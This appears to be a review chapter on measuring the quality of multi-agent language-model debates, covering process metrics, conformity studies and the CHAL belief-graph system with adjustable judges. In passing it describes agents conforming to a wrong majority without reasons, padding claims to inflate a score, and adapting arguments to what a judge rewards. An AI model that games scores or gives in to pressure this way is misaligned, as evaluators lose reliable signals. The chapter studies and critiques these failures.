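*Responsiveness* depends on whether an agent moves closer to the rest of the group. If $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$ is the average stance of the other agents in the previous round, agent $a$ gets credit when

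$$\bigl|x_a^t-\mu_{-a}^{t-1}\bigr|<\bigl|x_a^{t-1}-\mu_{-a}^{t-1}\bigr|.$$

Pitre and colleagues weight this credit by the quality score but give no formula for the total. Averaging it the same way as engagement gives 0.27 for both versions of the car debate, because only the shops' agent earns credit in either. The residents' agent earns none because the other two agents started at +2 and −2, which average 0. Any move away from 0 therefore takes it further from their average, even if a good argument about road deaths persuaded it.

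To measure domination, they credit agent $a$ with influence whenever another agent moves closer to $a$'s previous stance:

$$I_a=\sum_{b\neq a}\sum_{t=2}^{T}q_b^t\;\mathbf 1\!\left[\,|x_b^t-x_a^{t-1}|<|x_b^{t-1}-x_a^{t-1}|\,\right].$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing each agent's influence by the total gives its share $p_a$, and *influence asymmetry* is

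$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log A},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{a}p_a\log p_a.$$

Asymmetry is 0 if influence is evenly spread and 1 if one agent has all of it. In the gradual version of the car debate, the air-quality agent has two thirds of the influence and the residents' agent has one third, so asymmetry is 0.42. After the capitulation, the air-quality agent has all of it and asymmetry is 1, a difference that engagement does not capture.

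However, the measure tracks positions, not arguments. The residents' agent got its third only because the shops' agent moved from −2 to 0, the position the residents' agent happened to hold. High asymmetry may also be justified. If only the air-quality agent noticed an error in the traffic model, the others should move towards its position. Pitre and colleagues accept that one-sided influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer, and they designed the measure for debates in which all agents should have an equal say.

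### Gradual agreement and sudden collapse

The fourth measure, *balance*, follows the spread of stances over time. Let $\sigma_t$ be their standard deviation in round $t$. The total convergence is $C_{\text{total}}=\sigma_1-\sigma_T$, the largest drop in a single round is $C_{\max}$, and $V$ is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing. Then

$$\text{Balance}=\left(1-\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1-\frac{V}{T-2}\right),$$

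where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second factor requires at least three rounds. Here are three ways the car debate could go:

| Course of the debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual agreement | +2, 0, −2 | +2, +1, 0 | +1, +1, +1 | 0.5 |
| Sudden collapse | +2, 0, −2 | +2, +2, +2 | +2, +2, +2 | 0 |
| No change | +2, 0, −2 | +2, 0, −2 | +2, 0, −2 | 1 |

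The spread falls from 1.63 to 0.82 to 0 in the first debate, so the largest drop is half the total. In the second, the agents converge all at once, so balance falls to zero, as intended. The third row shows a problem with the formula, which gives agents who never move a perfect score because they have no drop in spread and no reversals.

Balance also depends on the length of the debate. Agents who converge in equal steps score 0.5 over three rounds and 0.75 over five, so an evaluator should compare only debates of equal length. Pitre and colleagues stopped each debate as soon as the agents agreed. A group that collapses into agreement in the second round therefore has no balance score under the printed formula, even though balance is meant to detect this failure.

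Balance also cannot show what the group lost as it converged. Wan and colleagues measure the spread of stances by their entropy, which is 0.64 when three agents split two to one and 0 when they all agree, and they report it next to the share of facts that survived. A council could use both numbers to see whether the worry about disabled residents disappeared just as the agents came to agree.

### Debates that researchers broke on purpose

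To check that each measure detects the right fault, Pitre and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to misbehave in political debates. These are the proportions by which each score fell compared with ordinary debates:

| Instructed fault | Engagement | Responsiveness | Even spread of influence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents refuse to change position | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Agents ignore each other | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
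| Agents agree without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| One agent dominates | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Agents flip back and forth | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| The group collapses early | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Each measure fell most under the fault it was built to detect. Some of this follows from the formulas, since agents who stop changing their stances necessarily score low on engagement. The rows on flipping and on agreement without evidence are more informative. Agents who flip back and forth change their stances a lot, so engagement could hardly have fallen by 58% unless the judge had marked down their reasoning. The measures therefore depend more on model judges than they appear to. The faults were also easy for the judge to detect because the researchers had instructed the agents to show them. An agent that gives in for bad reasons and then writes a fluent justification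 would be harder to detect.

### Agreement with people and with correct answers

The average of the four process measures picked the debate that human annotators preferred in 70% to 75% of pairs, compared with 56% to 63% for a model judge's scores. The average did better than the judge in all eight combinations of topic and models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few pairs. Length did not predict which debate people preferred. One of the four measures, how evenly influence was spread, did about as well alone (65% to 76%) as all four together.

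A more serious problem is that Pitre and colleagues told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are nearly the same qualities that the measures capture. The result shows that the formulas match what people mean by these words, but not that people would have valued these qualities unprompted, or that debates with more of them reach better-supported conclusions. A better test would be to ask one group of annotators which debate a council should rely on, without suggesting any criteria.

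The researchers could test the link between process scores and correct answers on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They gave the agents complementary roles, such as sceptic and verifier. Combined process scores correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for a model judge and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When most agents started with a wrong answer, they reached the right one in 74% of debates with high process scores and 40% of debates with low scores.

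Part of that gap is built into the measures. On multiple-choice questions, engagement counts how often agents switch answers, and a group with a wrong majority can rarely recover unless an agent switches. Debates in which no agent switched therefore scored low and were almost certain to fail. It would help to know how often high-scoring debates abandoned a *correct* majority, because a group that switches readily can also lose right answers. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so pushing agents towards ever more engagement might make them less accurate.

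All of these debates used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from 2024 that were already old when Pitre and colleagues presented the work in 2026. Newer models may fail in other ways, or their better prose may make the same failures harder to notice.

### Conformity that looks like responsiveness

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group. An agent that did this would move towards the others and earn credit for responsiveness, which on multiple-choice questions means switching to an answer that more of the other agents support. The judge's quality score is the only safeguard, and it is a limited one. In the deliberately broken debates, agreement without evidence lowered responsiveness by only 31%.

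*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) counts how often agents change a correct minority answer to the wrong majority answer, and reports this separately from beneficial corrections. It is right to separate bad conformity from good, but doing so requires an answer key.

Without an answer key, an evaluator can at least check whether other agents caused an agent to change its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer MMLU-Pro questions separately. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. Copies changed their answers in 37% of cases when they reconsidered alone. In the cases where they kept their answers, they adopted another copy's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the answers without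 reasons.

An evaluator who counts every change towards the group as an effect of the debate would therefore include many changes that would have happened anyway. The rate varies by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so an evaluator cannot correct for it with a standard figure. The council would have to run its own control by asking each agent to reconsider the car ban with no messages from the others.

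Hao and colleagues also found little sign that reasons moved agents toward correct answers. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer until it saw the others' reasoning and then adopted one of their answers. It went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. Over all the questions, a majority vote after full debate was 77.35% accurate, the same as after the copies had reconsidered alone, and debate used 57% more text. However, these were single-round debates among copies of one older model, which can learn little from each other.

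Even the stances that agents report may be a poor guide to what they would conclude without pressure. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After a model had answered correctly, scripted agents unanimously gave the capital of another country. As the model was about to answer again, the researchers used a method that translates its internal activity into words. They measured how often "Spain", which nobody had mentioned, ranked among the 100 most likely words, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country.

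In models that had given in, the original country still appeared more often than the unrelated one, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 and 24 points in two others, and only 3 points in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid the model's own first answer, the difference was at least 25 points in all four. A model can evidently state the group's answer while still working out a premise that points to its own. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. An agent that gives up its opposition to a car ban has no obvious equivalent of "Spain", so a council could not easily repeat the test.

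Hiding the first answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. An agent can therefore look independent or conformist because of a prompt detail unrelated to the arguments.

### Debates that change what agents say more than what they choose

Qian's experiment with 50 opinion questions points to the opposite problem, agents that hardly change position at all. The committees had two or three models, and each turn came with the friendly instruction to seek common ground, the hostile one to stress-test every position, or neither. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models, and others mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models from other developers. In each turn, a model wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own view. Qian then analysed the same debates in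 five layers:

| Layer | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Stated agreement | The agents' labels under different tones | 70.7–96.3% strong agreement when friendly, 9.5–19.3% when hostile |
| B. Agreement in the text | Each label and another model's reading of the reply | The two matched in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C. Change in a turn | An agent's chosen option before and after | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of two-agent turns |
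| D. Strength of position | The probabilities two models gave to possible answers | Choices stayed nearly certain, but one model endorsed its reasons less |
| E. Change over the debate | An agent's first and last choice | The same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Layer B shows that the agents did not merely attach different labels to similar replies. The hostile instruction produced more critical text, but the agents that read it almost always kept their answers.

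When an agent switched, it had usually just conceded. If its partner leaned towards disagreeing and the agent then strongly agreed with the partner, the agent switched every time in the committees of GPT models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, although there were only 16 to 20 such turns of each kind. In one of these turns, GPT-5.6 Terra switched from answering that homosexuality is "not a moral issue" to answering that it is "morally acceptable". Inkling had replied that, as people ordinarily understand the survey question, Terra's first answer could look like a refusal to answer it. Terra now read the question differently but had hardly changed its moral view, yet any measure that counts changes of option would record a change of mind.

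In layer D, Qian looked for smaller effects by giving an agent two versions of a prompt that contained everything it had seen before a turn. One version ended with the other agent's actual argument. The other ended with a dull sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it was about as long as the argument. After each version, the agent rated its own earlier position from 1 to 7. The filler controlled for the possibility that a longer prompt alone would lower the rating.

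In turns where both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after an argument. Its most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases after an objection, but in only 1 of 87 after strong support. Inkling's ratings barely changed. So at least one model responded to the content of the message, even though its choice stayed the same. The comparison cannot show whether the model responds to any objection or only to good ones. An evaluator could test this by adding a third copy of the prompt that ends with an argument human experts consider worthless.

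### What to make of agents that rarely change position

The agents may have changed their positions so rarely because they had little to disagree about. Even without instructions about tone, 64.7% to 92.4% of replies expressed strong agreement. When two models both reject the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls, neither has a reason to switch.

Qian partly addressed this by secretly ordering one agent to oppose the other's conclusion. Among the agents facing this opposition, the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but these agents changed their choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The opposition may not have been very convincing, because the agents could also see their opponent's original answer, which often supported the view the opponent was now attacking. Qian suggests that the agents also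 seldom changed their choice because they all had the same prompt and similar knowledge, so they rarely heard a consideration that was new to them. If so, a council would get more out of its debate by giving one agent the ambulance records and another the shops' accounts than by telling them to argue harder, though nobody has tested this directly.

These results are a problem for any measure that rewards revision. If an agent switches in 5% of turns and the judge scores its reasoning 0.8, its engagement score in the multiple-choice version is only 0.04. The agent could be dogmatic, or it could have heard nothing that should have changed its mind. The martingale norm does not distinguish between these cases, because it sets no minimum amount of revision. Agents that never change their answers also get a perfect score for balance, so averaging the measures can hide the problem.

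Engagement also doesn't measure the revisions that may matter most to a council. Suppose the air-quality agent starts by supporting a complete ban, then adds permits for disabled drivers after hearing from the residents' agent. Its stance is still +2, so its engagement is zero. In one of Qian's debates, Inkling likewise kept its choice but dropped its claim that university education is a fundamental right, because another agent had objected. To catch such changes, an evaluator has to compare the agents' reasons and conditions from round to round, as well as their stances.

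A designer could also raise the engagement score without improving anything, by instructing agents to begin with exaggerated positions. If the shops' agent starts at −2 instead of −1 and ends at 0, it gets twice as much credit for engagement, though its final view is the same. Engagement is therefore a poor target for training. Steadiness is also a poor target, since the tests of retraction under questioning provided no evidence that it is good in itself.

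### A model's confidence as a check on its reasoning

Much of this depends on the model judge that scores reasoning, so an independent signal would be useful. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tried using the probabilities that a language model gives to each word as it writes. In their debates about student essays, one copy of GPT-4o mini (the Constructor) argued for a range of marks, and another (the Auditor) challenged its argument. GPT-5 mini then rated both arguments on how well they kept to the assigned role, justified their claims and cited the essay. It also flagged severe failures such as invented evidence.

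Confidently worded arguments tended to get better ratings, but the link was modest, with an average correlation of 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Given a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged argument, confidence could be used to identify the flagged one about 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor, compared with 50% by guessing. These figures are on the high side because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each quality. They tested only essay marking, with one family of models, and describe the results as preliminary.

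The signal was weakest for the critic, the role where an evaluator of debates most needs help. Keramati and colleagues suggest that support for a position is more predictable, whereas a critic can choose from many possible objections. If so, low confidence might sometimes indicate an unusual objection rather than a bad one. In the car debate, the first agent to mention ambulances might well write with less certainty than an agent repeating the familiar point about air quality.

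### Comparing agents with groups of people

None of these measures has a natural scale. An engagement score of 0.25 might be low for a public meeting and high for a committee of experts. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline from 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, posted short public messages, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then privately rated their agreement again.

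The researchers then gave language models each participant's background and opening opinion and had these "digital twins" hold the discussion. The spread of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. Public opinions showed the same pattern less clearly, falling by 0.08 among people and 0.18 among twins, with wide margins of error. Both people and twins moved towards their partner's view, but the twins did so more strongly. One participant thought mainstream news was biased and untrustworthy, and still did at the end. The participant's twin wrote that it had changed its mind and moved from the lowest rating to the highest.

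After Chuang and colleagues trained the model on the human conversations, private spread fell by 0.06, slightly less than among people. This training makes agents better at imitating people, which is useful to a council that wants to rehearse a public meeting. It does not make them better at weighing arguments, because people can be stubborn. A twin that changes its mind for a good reason scores lower on this benchmark if its human counterpart would not have done the same.

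How far agents move may reflect the debate's setup more than its arguments. The twins, which agreed too readily, had to play people with opposing views and used a small model that tended to drift towards its partner's side. Qian's agents, which hardly moved, gave their own answers and often agreed from the start.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects to process measures more broadly. Scores for respectful, well-justified speech show how agents talk, but not whether they reason together. Flechtner's alternative is the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as the importance of clean air, and rank some policies. For each pair of participants $i$ and $j$, the index compares how similar their ratings $C$ are with how similar their rankings $P$ are:

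$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\bigl|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\bigr|,$$

where $\rho$ is a rank correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. If two councillors' ratings correlate at 0.7 and so do their rankings, the index for the pair is 1. If their rankings correlate at only 0.2, it is 0. The index does not require agreement on policy. Two councillors who disagree about the ban *because* they disagree about the value of quiet streets can still score well.

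Five copies of one model with identical views would get a perfect score without any discussion, so Flechtner measures the diversity of views separately. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, the agents were about as polite as people. Their scores on the index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. Their views were initially about a third as diverse as those of a human assembly. Discussion brought people's views closer together but spread the agents' views further apart, and giving the agents personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

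A group of agents can thus score well on conduct while leaving out most of the views a real assembly would contain. Before drawing conclusions from how three agents influenced one another over the car ban, the council could give a sample of residents the same list of considerations and check whether any agent's initial views were close to those of the residents who object most.

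## Experiments that vary the judge's standards

An evaluator can find out how much a judge's standards affect the verdict by repeating a debate with the same agents and a different judge. In the debate over the car ban, a judge who insists on figures will favour the side with the traffic counts, while one who cares most about what a city owes its disabled residents may favour the side that speaks for them. The residents who object most to the ban could distrust the verdict even if an agent argued exactly as they would, because they had no say in how the judge weighs arguments.

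In May 2026, Giovannelli and Kent presented CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), which they used to vary the judge's standards. The user chooses these standards before the debate.

### Beliefs stored as graphs

A CHAL agent keeps its belief as a graph of separate entries, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess which statements support which, as they would if the agents debated in ordinary prose. Assumptions and evidence rest on definitions, and claims rest on assumptions, evidence or other claims. A thesis at the top sums up the agent's position. The agent must also list objections to its own view and questions it cannot answer. For each claim, it must write out its reasoning in steps and make at least one prediction that could turn out to be false.

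Definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims each have a strength between 0 and 1, which the agent chooses and which is supposed to express a probability. No entry may be stronger than its weakest support. If $s_v$ is the strength of entry $v$, and $\text{dep}(v)$ is the set of entries it rests on, then

$$s_v\le\min_{u\in\text{dep}(v)}s_u.$$

Suppose an agent claims that the car ban would reduce serious injuries. It cites a street in another city where injuries fell after a closure (0.7) and assumes that drivers will not move to the side streets (0.5). The claim's strength can then be at most 0.5. If an opponent gives good reasons to expect more traffic on the side streets, and the assumption drops to 0.2, the program lowers the claim to 0.2 as well, so the council can see which weak point the argument depends on.

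The rule makes sense when a claim needs all its supports, but not when each support would be enough on its own. Five separate studies rated 0.6 should together make a claim more credible than any one of them does, but the rule still caps the claim at 0.6. Adding a sixth study rated 0.3 would lower the cap to 0.3, even if that study supported the same conclusion. The rule therefore gives an agent a reason to hide weaker supporting evidence.

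### Challenge, verdict and revision

In each round, every agent challenges particular entries in the others' graphs and says whether it is undermining, rebutting or undercutting them. The defender can refute the challenge, concede it or defer its answer. A separate judge then scores both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics. The judge does not know which outlook each agent has instructions to adopt. Each side's total is

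$$\sigma=w_L\,\sigma_L+w_E\,\sigma_E,\qquad w_L+w_E=1,$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_E$ are its scores for logic and ethics, and $w_L$ and $w_E$ are the weights the user has chosen. If the challenger leads by at least 0.15, the judge upholds the critique. If the defender leads by that much, the judge upholds the rebuttal. Anything closer counts as unresolved. The user also chooses what the judge means by logic and ethics, for example strict deduction or a mixture of methods, and utilitarian or duty-based ethics.

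One exchange from a debate about free will shows how much the weights can matter. The defender had cited brain recordings that predicted decisions with more than 90% accuracy, and had put the remaining errors down to measurement noise. The challenger asked how it could rule out that some decisions were truly undetermined. The defender described the statistical checks in the study, and the judge gave these scores:

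| Side | Logic | Ethics | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Defender | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, the exchange was unresolved. With the same four scores, the judge would have upheld the rebuttal if it had counted only logic, and the critique if it had counted only ethics.

The verdicts then force changes in the graphs. A defender that loses must weaken at least one entry and record the objection. If the defender wins, the program raises the strength of the entry it defended by 0.02, up to a total of 0.15, and does the same for the entries that support it. An unresolved exchange adds an open question. Afterwards, the agent can add new entries and withdraw old ones, but it cannot itself raise the strength of an existing entry.

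Giovannelli and Kent print one agent's complete belief before and after a debate. The score for its definition of the view that all mental events depend on the brain rose from 0.90 to 1.00, which means beyond reasonable dispute on CHAL's scale. In the note beside it, the agent still called the view philosophically contested. The rise probably came from credit passed down to the definition when the agent successfully defended other entries that rest on it, not from any new reason to accept the definition.

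### What thesis strength rewards

An agent does not choose the strength of its thesis. The program calculates it from the strengths $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of the $n$ claims the agent has not withdrawn:

$$s_\theta=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\right)\frac{n^p}{n^p+1}.$$

The first factor is the average strength of the claims, and the second rewards having more of them. The setting $p$ controls how large this reward is. At its default value of 1, one $n$ cancels and the formula becomes

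$$s_\theta=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n}{n+1}.$$

This is what the average would be if the agent had one extra claim with a strength of zero. A new claim of strength $c$ raises the result whenever

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i+c}{n+2}>\frac{\sum_i s_i}{n+1},\qquad\text{that is, whenever } c>s_\theta.$$

The new claim therefore only has to be stronger than the current thesis, which is always weaker than the average claim. One agent in the experiments began with claims of strength 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, which total 2.0 and give a thesis strength of 0.50. Adding another claim of 0.6 would raise the thesis strength to 0.52, although 0.6 is below the average of 0.67.

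Giving some credit for breadth is reasonable, because a position with several independent reasons can survive the loss of one. But the formula counts claims whether or not they are independent. An agent could split "the ban would make the air cleaner" into one claim about soot and another about nitrogen dioxide, and its thesis would look stronger. The formula also doesn't account for how the claims combine. If the thesis needs all three claims above to be true, and they are independent, its probability is about 0.29. Adding a fourth necessary claim of 0.6 would lower that to 0.18 but raise the thesis strength.

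CHAL encourages agents to use this formula. Before each free revision, the program shows an agent how much it would gain by strengthening its claims, adding one or withdrawing the weakest. Opponents can attack a doubtful new claim in the next round, but no one can challenge a claim added after the last round, so the final score can include unchallenged claims.

A second measure, the Agent Performance Score, records how well an agent did in the exchanges. It is the average of these points over every exchange in which the agent took part:

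| Verdict | Points for the challenger | Points for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Critique upheld | +1 | −1 |
| Rebuttal upheld | −0.5 | +1 |
| Unresolved | 0 | +0.25 |

The agent with the highest score wins the debate. If two agents challenge each other equally often and the judge never decides between them, both get 0.125, so an agent can have a positive score without winning any argument.

### The same two agents under three judges

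In the main experiment, two agents debated the question "Does free will exist?" One, the Empiricist, accepted only what observation and experiment could support. It held that people have free will in the sense that they respond to reasons without coercion, but not in the sense that their choices are undetermined. The other, the Supernaturalist, treated faith as a source of knowledge alongside reason and defended undetermined choice and a non-physical mind. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten five-round debates under each of three judges. One judge scored only logic, one gave logic and ethics equal weight, and one scored only ethics, using a duty-based system derived from Immanuel Kant. Each agent's stored belief was the same at the start of every debate.

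| | Logic only | Equal weights | Ethics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates won by the Empiricist | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Debates won by the Supernaturalist | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Empiricist's average performance score | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Supernaturalist's average performance score | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| Unresolved exchanges | 7.8% | 11.8% | 73.2% |
| Empiricist's thesis strength (0.50 at the start) | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
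| Supernaturalist's thesis strength (0.53 at the start) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The wins under the ethics judge add up to 11, probably because one debate was a tie and counted for both agents.

The judge's standards clearly affected who won. But the Supernaturalist's nine wins should be given less weight because the ethics judge picked a winner in only about 13 of the roughly 50 exchanges in each debate. On average, the Supernaturalist won eight or nine of these and the Empiricist about five. Most of the other exchanges were disputes about evidence or method, in which the judge found no ethical difference between the two sides.

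This also explains why both theses ended at 0.52. An unresolved exchange adds an open question to a belief but does not weaken any entry, so the agents had little to revise. The ethics judge had hardly tested either position, but a council that compared only the final strengths might mistakenly conclude that both had held up better under the ethics judge than under the logic judge.

When the ethics judge did decide, it sometimes applied a moral standard to a question of fact. In one exchange, the Empiricist argued that brain activity determines choices. The judge gave this position 0.1 and the challenge 0.9 because denying free will undermines people's standing as moral agents. Suppose a city's judge reasoned this way about a forecast that the car ban would hurt shops. It could reject the forecast for weakening the case for a policy that protects health, even though the shops' takings could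 still fall. A council that wants its values to count should apply them to claims about what the city ought to do and have a judge of evidence assess the forecasts.

The results for equal weights do not fall neatly between the other two. The Empiricist did better than under logic alone, although half of each total came from a standard that favoured its opponent. Giovannelli and Kent say that the judge upheld more critiques because the Kantian standard gave challengers another way to attack claims that deny free choice. This should have helped the Supernaturalist, but its challenges succeeded 49% of the time under both judges, while the Empiricist's success rate rose from 68% to 79%. Some of the rise may be due to chance, but a council still could not safely assume that mixing two standards would give results between those of each standard alone.

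The judge could reach opposite verdicts even under one standard. In two debates with the ethics judge, the Empiricist attacked the assumption that moral responsibility implies free will, pointing out that under many theories people are responsible even if their choices are determined. Both times, the Supernaturalist replied that responsibility in this sense is weaker than truly deserving praise or blame. In one debate, the judge gave the Supernaturalist 0.8 and the Empiricist 0.3, reasoning that holding people responsible only to keep order treats them as tools. In the other, it reversed the scores on the grounds that the Supernaturalist was demanding a kind of freedom most people could not show they had.

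Giovannelli and Kent attribute the contradiction to a real tension in Kantian ethics rather than an error in CHAL. They may be right, since a human Kantian could feel the force of both arguments. But a judge that answered partly at random would produce the same pattern. The simplest check would be to give the judge the same exchange twenty times, which they do not report doing. If its verdict kept changing, the contradiction would be evidence of an unreliable judge, not of a tension in Kantian ethics.

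Agents can also adapt to what a judge rewards. Under the logic judge, the Supernaturalist lost its arguments about the soul and rebuilt its case from psychology and neuroscience. Its evidence entries rose from two to about nine, and its position became almost unrecognisable. The agent could have been responding sensibly to good objections, or it could have learned what the judge wanted. The second explanation is plausible because the debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* often chose the side their judge was supposed to favour.

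### A third agent and other topics

In another experiment, Giovannelli and Kent added a Phenomenologist to the free-will debates with equal weights. This agent treated first-person experience as a source of knowledge. They converted each final belief into a long list of numbers and plotted it on a map where similar beliefs should lie close together. Over ten runs, each agent's final beliefs lay closer together than they had without the Phenomenologist. This suggests that a more varied group might reach similar conclusions each time, which is directly relevant to the council's problem with Monday and Tuesday.

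The researchers credit the variety of outlooks for the result, but adding an agent also increased the amount of criticism. Each agent had to answer about 50 challenges instead of 25. To separate the two effects, they could have added a second Empiricist or let the original two agents challenge each other twice as often. The map is also a rough guide, since it reduces thousands of numbers to two dimensions, and beliefs can be close together without being well supported.

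Which agent did best depended on the score used. The Empiricist won nine of the ten debates on performance, but the Phenomenologist finished with a slightly stronger thesis on average, 0.42 against 0.39. The performance score rewards winning exchanges, while the thesis score rewards having many claims left at the end.

To show that CHAL can handle other subjects, Giovannelli and Kent ran one debate on each of three topics. The Empiricist again won the debate on free will, which had a logic judge. The debate on the genetic modification of future generations was close. The Constructivist, which saw knowledge as a product of social practice, beat the Rationalist on performance by 0.13 to 0.04, but its thesis was slightly weaker, at 0.46 against 0.48. These debates show that the program works on different topics, but with only one run each, they don't show how often it would give the same result.

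The belief graph was most useful on the third topic, whether AI should have rights. The Panpsychist, which regarded consciousness as a basic feature of reality, relied on a theory that measures consciousness by how much information a system integrates. Its opponent, the Skeptic, objected that nobody had validated this measure on digital hardware, and the Panpsychist conceded. The claims that depended on the measure eventually fell to 0.10, while the Panpsychist's moral premise, that whatever has experiences matters morally, stayed at 0.80. The graph shows that the position collapsed over a factual question, not over values. A council could use a belief graph to learn that its agents agree about what the city owes disabled residents and disagree only about how many would qualify for permits.

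However, the same debate shows that when an agent draws the graph badly, the program can weaken a claim for the wrong reason. One of the claims that fell to 0.10 was that conscious AI systems should have rights, which could be true even if no AI system is conscious. The Panpsychist had listed "advanced AI is probably conscious" as support for this claim, so the program weakened it when that support came into doubt.

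### Defensible by a stated standard

Giovannelli and Kent think a CHAL debate identifies the position that is most defensible under a stated standard, not the truth about free will. In their view, the system's merit is that it makes this standard explicit. Every judge applies some standard, so it is better for the user to know which one and be able to change it.

This is a good reason to report results separately for each set of standards. The council could ask shopkeepers, cyclists and disabled residents to write down what they want a judge to value, then run the debate once with each list. If permits for disabled drivers do well under every list, the council can adopt them without deciding whose values come first. If the ban wins under one list and loses under another, more debate between agents probably won't settle the matter, and the councillors will have to choose between the lists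 themselves.

Giovannelli and Kent also describe the result as a "proxy for truth", which is harder to accept. The logic judge and the ethics judge favoured incompatible accounts of free will, so their results cannot both be good guides to the truth about it. Giovannelli and Kent reply, in effect, that by "truth" they mean the strongest and most defensible position available, because they doubt that such questions have an objectively correct answer. But if there is a correct answer, a position does not come closer to it by doing well under a standard the user happened to select.

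A stated standard also doesn't replace the values a model already has. Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge that setting the weight for ethics to zero removes the ethics score but not the moral leanings the model acquired in training.

### A judge that steers the debate and scores it

The most serious problem with the experiments is that the judge affects the results in two ways. Its verdicts steer the debate by deciding which entries an agent must weaken. They also supply the points for the performance score and, through the weakened entries, affect the strength of each thesis. When Giovannelli and Kent changed the judge, they therefore changed both the debate and the way of measuring it, so the scores were likely to change too.

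An evaluator could separate the two effects by saving the debates and having the ethics judge score those steered by the logic judge, and vice versa. If the Supernaturalist won only when the ethics judge did the scoring, whichever judge had steered the debate, the standards would have changed the marks but not the quality of its arguments. If it also did better with the logic judge after a debate steered by the ethics judge, the steering would have changed what it argued. People who had no part in the debate could also rate the final beliefs without knowing which judge had shaped them.

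The experiments also don't compare CHAL with a single agent that revises its own belief, or with versions of CHAL that lack the graph or the advice about thesis strength. Giovannelli and Kent argue that no existing test fits their system, so they change its settings one at a time and check that it responds as intended. Their results show that the choice of judge matters, but they provide no evidence that the debate, the graph or the advice produces better beliefs than the model would have reached alone.

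OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, played every agent and every judge. The instructions gave the agents different starting points. On a map of 120 opening beliefs about free will, most of CHAL's 12 outlooks formed separate groups, although the Empiricist, Bayesian, Skeptic and Nihilist overlapped. But an instruction to think like a Phenomenologist does not give a model new facts. If o4-mini's training never covered a particular objection, none of the agents will raise it and the judge will not detect that it is missing.

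The effect of changing the judge may also depend on the question. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual puzzles, which have right answers, and removed the instruction for their judge to be sceptical. The judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 when it heard one adviser but by only 0.014 when it heard a full debate. A stronger judge's score hardly changed in either case. Hearing a critic seems to have made the weaker judge less dependent on its instructions. But making a judge less sceptical is a much smaller change than replacing logic with ethics, and a critic can point to a bug in a program more easily than to a mistake in someone's values.

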